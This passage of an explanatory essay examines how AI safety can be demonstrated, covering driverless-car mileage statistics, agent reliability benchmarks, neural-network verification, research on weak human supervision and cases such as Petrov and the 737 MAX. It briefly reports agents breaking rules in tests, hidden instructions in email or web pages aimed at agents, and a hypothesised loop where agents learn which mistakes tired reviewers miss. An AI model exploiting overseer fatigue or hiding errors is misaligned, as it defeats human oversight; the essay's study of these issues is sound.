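Waymo has driven 271 million driverless miles, but the 275-million-mile threshold applies only if there are no deaths, and Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes by 127 million miles. Two failures raise the 3 in the rule of three to about 6.3. If each fatal crash counts as one death, Waymo would need roughly 580 million miles in total, with no further fatal crash, to show that it matches the 2013 death rate. Two fatal crashes in 127 million miles are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 5.7 per 100 million miles, which is from about a fifth of the national average to about five times it.

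Waymo has driven enough miles to show a reduction in injuries. Under Kalra and Paddock's formula, detecting a 20% reduction in reported injuries takes 161 million miles, and Waymo has driven much further than that with a much larger reduction. Deaths may well have fallen by a similar amount, since serious-injury crashes fell even more than injury crashes in general. But this inference assumes that the software's fatal errors would have the same causes as its ordinary ones, and the closed-lane incidents give some reason to doubt that.

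*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo based their mileage estimates on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection is right for large improvements. For an 80% reduction in deaths, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives about 177 million miles, but even a car that never killed anyone would need 275 million. The objection does not affect their 11-billion-mile figure, because a fleet would have about 100 deaths over that distance, enough for the approximation to work.

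Another objection concerns fleet size. One RAND estimate was that measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving. In an exchange on an engineering mailing list, the software researcher Derek Jones called this estimate "just silly" because it assumed only 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to prove a car safe before mass use, which is a different problem from judging a fleet already on the road. Regulators can see from accident statistics that most large airliners have been safe, but when they certify a new type, they have to decide whether it will be an exception.

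Large fleets of cars make the statistics feasible, but the public has to share the road with them while the evidence is being collected.

All these calculations also assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same, which Strigini accepts is usually false. Waymo's miles come from many versions of its software. If Waymo updated its cars every month and restarted the count each time, a month without a death at 4 million miles a week would show only that the death rate was below about 17 per 100 million miles, or 16 times the 2013 average. Strigini still finds the simple calculation useful, because a claim that fails it under ideal assumptions will also fail under realistic ones.

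### Ordinary software has the same problem

This arithmetic isn't specific to AI. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993), applied it to programs written by people. Software doesn't wear out, so a faulty program gives the same wrong answer whenever the same conditions recur. But those conditions arise unpredictably, so the failures look random from outside, and testers can estimate their rate only by waiting for them.

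Butler and Finelli considered a flight system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for 10 billion hours on average before failing, so testers running one copy would wait more than a million years on average to see a failure. If they ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait 114 years.

They also examined a popular shortcut, fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input was 98% after programmers had removed one bug and 0.08% after they had removed six. The flight system needs a rate of about 3 in 10<sup>15</sup>. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and waiting for the last one to cause a failure would take 340,000 years, because failures become rarer as the program improves.

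Having several teams write separate versions and combining their outputs by vote doesn't avoid the problem either. The method depends on the versions failing for unrelated reasons, and confirming that at such low failure rates would take the same impossible amount of testing.

The exception is a system that acts rarely and that engineers can test quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated the expected time to the first failure when each test takes a tenth of a second:

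| How often the system receives an input | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 times a second | 1.14 million years |
| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 32 years |
| Once a day | 1.3 years |
| Once a month | 16 days |

Flight controls are at the top of the table, and the reactor's trip is near the bottom because the plant needs it about once a year and a technician can simulate high pressure in minutes. By the rule of three, 300 successful tests under realistic conditions would show that the trip fails on no more than 1% of demands, which is the threshold for integrity level 2. Level 4 would take 30,000 tests. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the standard defining these levels highly recommends statistical testing of software at level 4, but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

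Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by calculating how much a failure-free record should raise confidence in a system. If engineers start with no idea of the failure rate, a system that has run for t hours without failing has a chance of about t/(t + s) of running for another s hours without failing. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting another billion. High confidence therefore has to come mostly from what engineers knew before the test began.

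Engineers can compare hand-written software with its specification, read the code, and prove that parts of it are correct. Johnson and Butler say in *Design for Validation* that such proofs are practical only if the designers plan for them, which favours systems with few interacting parts. None of these methods measures the software's failure rate. Nobody has ever tested an airliner's software for 3 billion hours before approving it, and confidence in such software is a judgement based on how engineers built it and on the record of similar systems.

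Supporters of AI can fairly complain of a double standard if regulators demand a billion hours of evidence from a learned model. But a learned model also lacks much of the other evidence available for conventional software. Its specification is partial at best, and inspecting its parameters explains little about how it behaves. The case for its safety therefore depends more heavily on testing, which is the weakest support for claims about rare failures.

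### How consistent current models are

AI agents fail far too often for testers to have to wait centuries to see a failure. Rabanser and colleagues needed only five attempts at each task to find failures. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 assistant tasks from GAIA, such as finding information on the web and working with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made the agents' tools fail a fifth of the time and changed the format of the data.

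Their twelve measures fall into four groups:

- **Consistency:** whether repeated attempts have the same result, follow similar steps and cost about the same.
- **Robustness:** whether the agent copes with failing tools, new formats and reworded requests.
- **Predictability:** whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, and is higher when it is right than when it is wrong.
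- **Safety:** how often the agent breaks a rule, such as changing a booking without permission, and how much harm that could do.

The main consistency measure scores each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed, then averages the scores. A task that succeeds in all five of its attempts scores 1, and one that succeeds in four scores 0.36. A task that fails all five also scores 1, so the measure means little unless read alongside accuracy.

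Accuracy improved substantially over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and barely any on GAIA. Even the newest models often succeeded at a task on one attempt and failed it on another. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when someone reworded the request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to approach a task.

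The results on confidence matter for any plan in which an AI hands decisions to a person when its confidence is low. Recent models' stated confidence was closer to their overall success rate. On GAIA, however, it had not become better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones, and for some of the newest models it was worse. If a model reports 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time, its confidence matches its average accuracy but gives an operator no way to tell when to step in.

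Safety did improve. The most capable models broke the fewest rules, and most violations were mild. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall score so that an average could not hide rare catastrophes.

Two benchmarks are a narrow basis for conclusions about AI in general, and developers have since released stronger models. But a newer test suggests that the gap between ability and consistency remains. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four closely related ones. One question shows a row of coffee mugs, and the model has to count those with no steam rising from them. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated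 tries and related questions.

Part of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time has only an 89% chance of being right four times in a row. The questions are also harder for AI than easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong. But the top five models could answer at least one question in every group, so their errors usually didn't come from lacking the skill entirely. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with perception than with text. This is a concern for general-purpose models that must rely on camera images to act.

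A controller needs far higher accuracy than either test measures. If the reactor's model made one dangerous mistake per 100,000 settings, it would be 99.999% accurate but would still make one about every six days. It has an advantage over a chatbot because it is a small, fixed network, so it returns the same feed rate for the same readings every time, and people can prove things about it without running it.

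### Proofs about neural networks

Formal verification means a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification. For neural networks, the best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. An early design stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in under 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers describing the distance, direction, heading and speeds of the two aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

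Guy Katz and colleagues built Reluplex (2017), a tool to check these networks. Each network has 300 internal units, and each unit passes on its input if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero. Once the tool fixes which units are passing on their input, the rest of the network is only multiplication and addition, so standard methods can find its worst output over a range of inputs.

For example, suppose a network with a single unit sets the reactor's feed to 8 − 2 × max(0, P − 6), where P is the pressure in bar and a result of zero or less closes the valve. An engineer wants to prove that the valve is closed at 10 bar or more. At those pressures the unit is always on, so the formula becomes 20 − 2P. This is zero at 10 bar and falls as the pressure rises, so the valve is closed at every pressure of 10 bar or more, including those nobody has tested.

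With 300 units, there are 2<sup>300</sup> possible on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. Reluplex rules out huge groups of them at once, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the size of the network. Under one rule, a network must not advise "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved that all 42 networks tested follow this rule within set ranges of distance and speed. For a different rule, it found an input that made a network give the wrong advice, which is also useful.

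These proofs cover single pieces of advice, but ACAS Xu is meant to prevent collisions over a whole encounter. Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran (2022) checked the early prototype networks together with the movement of the aircraft. They assumed perfect sensors, a drone that follows advice instantly and another aircraft that flies in a straight line. Even so, they found situations in which following the networks' advice led to a collision. The rules that Katz and colleagues had proved still held, but they weren't enough to keep the aircraft apart.

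Verification tools can now handle much larger networks. Since 2022, their annual competition, VNN-COMP, has included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million adjustable numbers, though the largest open language models have a trillion or more. The rule to prove for VGG-16 is also much weaker than a collision rule. It requires only that if the network labels a particular photograph correctly, very small changes to the image won't alter the label. A tool can prove this for a photograph of a pedestrian, but it can't prove that the network will recognize every pedestrian, because nobody can specify that as a rule.

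Model size is only part of the obstacle to proving an AI system safe. A faster tool might one day check a model with a trillion parameters against a precise rule, but people would still have to supply the rule. They can do so for a controller with three numerical inputs, at least for the most dangerous conditions, and a proof can then cover the rare cases that testing would miss. The proof applies to one fixed network, so engineers must repeat it after every update.

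### Which uses the evidence can support

In the reactor example, the amount of evidence needed depends on what it has to prove. Suppose the owner wants no more than one accident in 400 years. If the learned model controls the feed with no trip, showing this takes 1,200 reactor-years without an accident, or 120 years at ten identical plants. If there is an independent trip that fails on 0.5% of demands, engineers only have to show that the model causes no more than one demand every two years. That takes six reactor-years without a demand, or about seven months at the ten plants. Because the trip nearly always prevents an accident when a demand occurs, engineers can also count the model's mistakes without waiting for an explosion.

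Statistical evidence works best when failures are fairly frequent, do limited harm and can be counted from records. Injury crashes on city streets are frequent enough and can be counted, but they can do serious harm. Breast screening comes close to meeting all three conditions when radiologists still read every image. Limits on early use can help a new system meet them. A company might start with ten cars at 20 miles per hour and add more as the cars accumulate miles, though this only reduces the harm from failures that happen at low speed.

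A rare catastrophe, such as a weapon system starting a war, is too harmful to allow even once in order to learn from it. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, thirty years without a disaster shows only that the yearly risk is below about 10%. People have no better statistical proof of their own reliability in such cases, though they may have a longer record and the option of waiting for more information before acting.

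It is also hard to show that a system is safe if it keeps changing, and a developer's updates are only one source of change. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that an AI system can be safe in static tests but unsafe over time. An agent with a memory may store something false in one session and treat it as established fact in the next, so its behaviour can drift even while the model stays the same. Like Parnas, they worry that people will rely on such a system too much, since serious failures may be too rare to correct their trust. They describe how such failures could develop but do not measure how often they do.

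The rule of three assumes that future situations will resemble those in the test, but an attacker looks for an input that makes the system fail and then repeats it. A model that errs on one input in a billion can therefore fail every time it is attacked. An agent that reads email or web pages is especially exposed because somebody can hide instructions in the text. Kasneci and Kasneci want a system outside the model to decide which actions the agent may take. A formal proof holds against an attacker because it covers the worst input in its range, but only while the attacker can't change the network or feed it false readings.

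## Whether people can supervise AI well enough

When nobody can show that an AI system is safe enough on its own, companies and regulators often rely on a person to approve its actions or watch it work. How much safety that person adds depends on how many of the system's errors they catch. Psychologists were measuring this long before chatbots existed, and most of their results are discouraging.

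### What automation leaves to the operator

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating a plant can make its operator's job harder. Designers automate whatever they can, often because they think people are unreliable, and leave the operator with the rest, including taking over when the automation fails. The operator then has to do the hardest part of the job with less practice, because the easy parts that used to provide it have been automated.

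An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Because physical skills fade without use, an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner when an alarm sounds. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than in normal operation.

The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that people running plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but an operator with 40 seconds before a reactor bursts doesn't have time to do that.

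Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and at Buncefield nobody noticed in time.

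Bainbridge's most serious objection was that owners install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to check those decisions. The operator can't redo the calculation in time, so they can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. She called this "an impossible task", which is too strong as a general rule because checking is sometimes much easier than deciding. An operator who couldn't calculate the best feed rate can still see the pressure climbing. But an automatic trip can detect rising pressure more reliably. People are most needed for dangers that the instruments don't show, and those are harder to check.

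*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields that depend heavily on technology, found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but that the problems Bainbridge described remained.

### Following a wrong instruction

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. The psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues studied it in an experiment with 80 students, published in 1999 and described in *Automation*, her report for NASA. In a simple flight simulator, the students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed a point on the map or a gauge went into the red.

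Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid missed six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The table shows the average number of events that students handled correctly. The last figure for the wrong instructions is the total minus the other results.

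| Events | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction from the aid | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. They also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, even though the gauges or map contradicted those instructions. Overestimating the aid's accuracy doesn't seem to explain these errors, since on average the students thought it was right about 82% of the time, and it was actually right 94% of the time.

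The aid still raised the overall score by five events, which supports using it if every event matters equally. But the students scored about 11 events higher where it worked and about 6 lower where it failed. If the events it got wrong had mattered twice as much as the others, it would have done more harm than good.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. The researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire they could check. Afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

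### Watching the road and still crashing

A supervisor can also look at a problem and fail to act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes three test-track experiments at Volvo Cars with 106 drivers. Each driver supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes. The vehicle in front then moved out of the lane, revealing either a stationary car or a garbage bag.

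Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking at the object. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's duty to supervise didn't prevent this. Victor and colleagues conclude that the drivers saw the object but didn't understand that they needed to act. A camera that checks whether drivers are watching the road would not have flagged these drivers.

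In related test-track experiments, nobody crashed when the car alerted the driver to take over before the same event. This is encouraging, but the alert depends on the car detecting that the driver needs to take over. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, found that drivers started to respond to hazards later when supervising automation than when driving manually, leaving less time to avoid a collision.

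### When the combination does worse

These experiments show particular ways supervision fails, but not how often a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared each combination with whichever did better alone.

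They measured the difference with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of the scores. A negative value means the combination did worse.

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating content | +0.19 |
| People better than AI alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than people alone | −0.54 |

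The gain for creating content could be due to chance, though the difference between creating and deciding was statistically significant. On average, combinations of people and AI did clearly better than people alone, with a g of 0.64. But when the AI alone was better than the people alone, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone.

One team ran the same experiment on different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. Explaining the AI's answers or showing its confidence made no significant difference on average.

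When AI makes better decisions than people, a person checking it tends to make the results worse. This is a problem for anyone who wants AI to decide because it is better, but with a person checking it for safety. However, average accuracy is the wrong measure for some supervisors. An operator who stops the reactor's feed too often will score badly but only reduce the plant's production, whereas an operator who misses one dangerous setting may let people die. A supervisor who can only stop the machine, and not substitute their own choice, could therefore be useful despite a poor score. They would still need to catch the dangerous errors, and the students in Skitka's experiment let most of the wrong instructions through.

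In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. In those three, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, but there were too few results to rule out chance. Results varied greatly between experiments, many of which used students or online workers instead of professionals.

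Later studies partly agree. The Swedish breast-screening trial fits the finding that AI helps people, but it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI, because the AI never worked alone. Experiments at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania allow a rough comparison.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish this from giving the AI one limited task, such as a sum, while keeping control of the reasoning. In their first experiment, 359 people solved seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

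About two-thirds of the participants could ask a chatbot for help. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way. Participants consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed that answer 80% of the time.

People without the chatbot got 46% of the puzzles right. Those with it got 71% right when it was accurate and 32% when it was faulty. Although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, people who had it rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without it.

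The 80% figure somewhat overstates the surrender, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach without help, and some participants would have made the same mistakes anyway. The fall from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm. If the chatbot was right on half the puzzles, participants with access to it averaged about 51%, which is better than people alone and about the same as the chatbot alone. In the earlier experiments, too, people did better with AI but improved little on what it achieved alone.

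### Approving an agent's actions

Supervising an AI agent is harder than reviewing one answer, because an agent may take dozens of steps and ask permission for many of them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people can't supervise agents well with current designs. Users have to judge whether each step is safe, follow the agent's plan and remember what it has already done, all while doing their own work. The agent also produces material faster than anyone can read it. After enough requests, users stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue".

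Experience doesn't prevent this. In research they cite, professional programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct because it passed its tests. Mikey Dickerson, the founding head of the US Digital Service, argues in Military Times that a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions is "not a safeguard but a design failure".

Mitchell and colleagues also argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", since people lose judgement and skill as they rely on the systems they are meant to check. There is some evidence of skill loss. Shaw and Nave cite a study by Budzyń and colleagues which suggests that doctors who repeatedly defer to AI during endoscopy can become worse at diagnosing without it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that students who used generative AI spent less time on maths problems and retained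 less knowledge. Its authors say calculators and search engines did not cause the same loss of knowledge. Both studies concern people who let AI do some of their work. Supervisors who no longer do the work could lose skill for the same reason, but neither study tests that directly.

The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, a tired user's quick approval counts as a success. Training could then favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next user less careful. An agent might also learn which mistakes people tend to miss. This is plausible, but the paper presents no experiment showing that the whole loop occurs.

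Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent carries out a plan while people are still trying to follow it. They also think agents are changing faster than people can adapt.

### One dangerous error in 10,000

Even an attentive reviewer has a difficult job when dangerous errors are rare. Suppose the reactor's owner slows the learned model down to 200 proposed feed changes a shift, and the operator must approve each one. If one proposal in 10,000 is dangerous, the operator sees 9,999 acceptable ones on average between dangerous ones, which takes about 50 shifts.

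In a year of 250 shifts, the operator reviews 50,000 proposals, of which five are dangerous. An operator who catches 70% of the dangerous ones stops an average of 3.5 a year and approves 1.5, or about one in every 33,000 approvals. Review therefore reduces the danger by a factor of only 3.3, while the lowest safety integrity level requires a factor of at least 10.

The operator will also reject some proposals that are fine. If this happens to 1% of them, there will be about 500 false alarms a year, and only one rejection in 144 will be correct. The operator will learn that their suspicions are nearly always wrong, and the manager will see about 500 needless delays.

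A 70% catch rate may be too optimistic. The students with Skitka's aid resisted only 35% of its wrong instructions, and Shaw and Nave's participants rejected 20% of the wrong answers they got when they consulted the AI. At 35%, more than three dangerous changes a year would get through. These were different tasks, so neither figure predicts how a trained operator would do. The plant couldn't work out the operator's catch rate from its own records either. An operator who caught all five errors in a year could still have a true catch rate as low as 55%, by the same 95% standard as the rule of three.

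Bainbridge's argument also has a limit, because automation can make the plant safer even if it makes the operator useless as a supervisor. Suppose a better model makes only one dangerous proposal in 100,000, and the operator becomes so complacent that they approve everything. One dangerous change would then get through every two years, down from three. It would be a mistake, though, to let the model take on more dangerous work on the assumption that the operator still catches 70% of its errors.

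### Rules that require a human

Laws and company policies often encourage that belief. Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people can't do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies therefore provide "a false sense of security". An agency can adopt a flawed system because a person will review its output, and both the agency and the seller can then avoid responsibility for the harm it causes. This goes further than Elish's point about the moral crumple zone, because the promise of review also helps the system gain approval.

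Working conditions make the problem worse. Green says that overseers have tight schedules and many cases to review (quoted in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that people can perform the proposed oversight. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. For the reactor, this would mean measuring how many dangerous proposals operators catch under realistic conditions before counting their approval as a safeguard.

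Green's argument is strongest against oversight meant to catch errors. It is weaker against appeals, where the person affected points out what to check.

### Remedies and how well they work

Simple reminders seem to do little. In a second experiment, Skitka tested 144 students, some alone and some in pairs. Neither a second person nor the word "Verify" beside every instruction significantly reduced errors. Telling students they must check each instruction didn't help either. Explaining automation bias and how to avoid it reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 out of six to 2.6, but had no effect on how often they missed events that the aid failed to announce.

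Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This should reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, and it leaves a record of disagreements. Steven Shaw gives similar advice in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026). Radiologists in the Swedish trial had similar instructions, but the trial didn't test the effect of those instructions separately. Reviewers also have to do the work twice, so the approach suits a doctor with ten minutes better than an operator with five seconds. It also won't help much if the reviewer's own judgement is poor, as with the fake hotel reviews.

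**Practising without the AI.** Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or training them on a simulator where that isn't possible. Airline pilots sometimes fly by hand for the same reason, The Straits Times notes. The case for this rests mainly on evidence that unused skills fade, which doesn't show that an hour's practice a week is enough to preserve them. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted operators to practise general problem-solving as well as particular responses. She thought operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, because they get the least practice at work.

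**Planting test errors.** A company can plant known errors and count how many the reviewer catches. Planting one per shift would give the reactor's operator 250 test errors a year alongside the five real ones. If the operator caught 175 of them, the company could estimate the catch rate for such errors at 70%, give or take about six percentage points. The company would also need a separate block to stop any planted command from reaching the valve.

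Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling operators about the planted errors might preserve their trust, but catching obvious planted errors is weak evidence that they would catch subtle mistakes. Frequent errors also don't guarantee vigilance. The aid in Skitka's study failed on 12% of events, and students still followed it.

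Planted errors may work better when reviewers find out immediately whether they were right. Dolan reports that in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, giving participants a 20-cent bonus for each correct answer, along with immediate feedback, raised their rejection of faulty advice from 20% to 42%. The experiment combined the money and the feedback, so it doesn't show which mattered more. Whoever plants an error can give instant feedback because they already know the answer, but nobody can do that for a real error that nobody has noticed.

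**Asking for fewer approvals.** Mitchell and colleagues would let agents take limited, low-risk actions without asking, group related actions into one review, and use automatic checks for anything that doesn't need judgement. Suppose each of the 10,000 reactor approvals takes 30 seconds, or about 83 hours in all. If an automatic check could clear 9,900 of them and leave the dangerous one among the remaining 100, the operator could spend 50 minutes on each in the same total time. But if the check wrongly cleared one dangerous proposal in ten, the operator would have to catch 78% of the other dangerous proposals to match the original 70%.

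Extra time alone may not help people catch an AI's mistakes. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people who consulted the chatbot followed 72% of its wrong answers with a 30-second limit and 75% with no limit. Reviewers need to use the time for an independent check, such as reading a separate sensor or working out their own answer.

None of these remedies gives an operator more time to respond than the process allows. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant shouldn't be built.

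## Who should prevail when people and logical systems disagree

If an automatic system responds to every emergency that develops within seconds, its operator will sometimes think the response is wrong. The proposal to keep AI out of dangerous decisions leaves those decisions to people or logical systems, but doesn't settle which should prevail when they disagree. Pilots, soldiers and hospital staff faced this problem long before learned models existed, and some of the resulting accidents are well documented.

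### A missile warning in 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, the computer behind the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, and within minutes it had reported five. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had orders to pass such a warning up the chain of command, according to RFE/RL. BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* adds that he had to base his decision on the computer's readouts and that no rule limited how long he could think. Instead of passing on the warning, he phoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He knew he was right when nothing had exploded 23 minutes later.

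The computer had put the signal through 28 or 29 checks and rated its reliability "highest", but Petrov had information that those checks didn't use. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) explains that the satellites' visual picture showed no launch, that an American attack would hardly consist of a few missiles, and that the system had been in service for only nine months. Ground radar showed nothing either. Petrov trusted the radar more than the satellites, but *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (Los Angeles Times, 2015) points out that radar could detect missiles only well after launch, so the lack of a detection was weak evidence at first.

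Petrov later put the odds that the warning was real at 50-50, which was probably too pessimistic. If the satellites gave one false warning a year, and a real surprise attack had a 1% chance of happening each year, about 99% of warnings would be false, even before anyone checked the radar. Soviet officers seem to have reasoned this way. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about 30 missile command centres an order to go on combat alert, and all but one recognized the mistake and ignored the order.

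Popular accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Podvig thinks this very unlikely, because the alarm seems to have reached the General Staff automatically, and Soviet plans called for launching nothing until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) counts at least three levels of command above Petrov's. At most, they would have issued a preliminary command, which makes a later launch order possible but fires no missiles. The surviving records are patchy, but if this account is right, both Petrov's judgement and the Soviet willingness to wait protected the country.

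A commission later found that the software had misclassified sunlight reflecting off clouds as a launch. Petrov was reprimanded for mistakes in his logbook.

### The 737 MAX

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had less time and had to counter a more active system. The aircraft's MCAS software moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down if a sensor showed the nose pointing too high relative to the airflow. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

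On a Lion Air flight from Jakarta in October 2018, that sensor read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down and the captain brought it back up more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, about 12 minutes after take-off. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after six minutes, also because of a false reading. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The pilots officially had final authority. If the tail moved by itself, the procedure was to flip two switches that cut power to its motor. But before the first crash, Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed, and the false reading also set off a stall warning and made the airspeed displays disagree. The pilots could tell that the nose was dropping, but they did not know why.

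A different crew had flown the same Lion Air aircraft with the same fault the day before, and had landed safely after using the switches. The Ethiopian crew used them too, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail by hand. After the power came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again. An off switch lets people overrule a machine only if they know when to use it and can still control the machine afterwards.

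Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and the grounding in the United States lasted 20 months. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree. It acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column. Pilots also have to train for such failures in a simulator.

### Two instructions over Überlingen

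On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were approaching each other at right angles, both at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a device that tracks nearby aircraft by radio and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision is likely. The devices on two aircraft coordinate, so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The official German investigation, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), reconstructed the last minute:

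| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The air traffic controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, and both aircraft start descending |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the instruction to climb, and the pilot in command answers that the controller is guiding them down |
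| 29 | The controller repeats the order to descend, then gives the wrong position for the other aircraft |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller doesn't hear |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

All 71 people died. The Boeing's crew had done what TCAS told them, and the Tupolev's crew had done what the controller told them.

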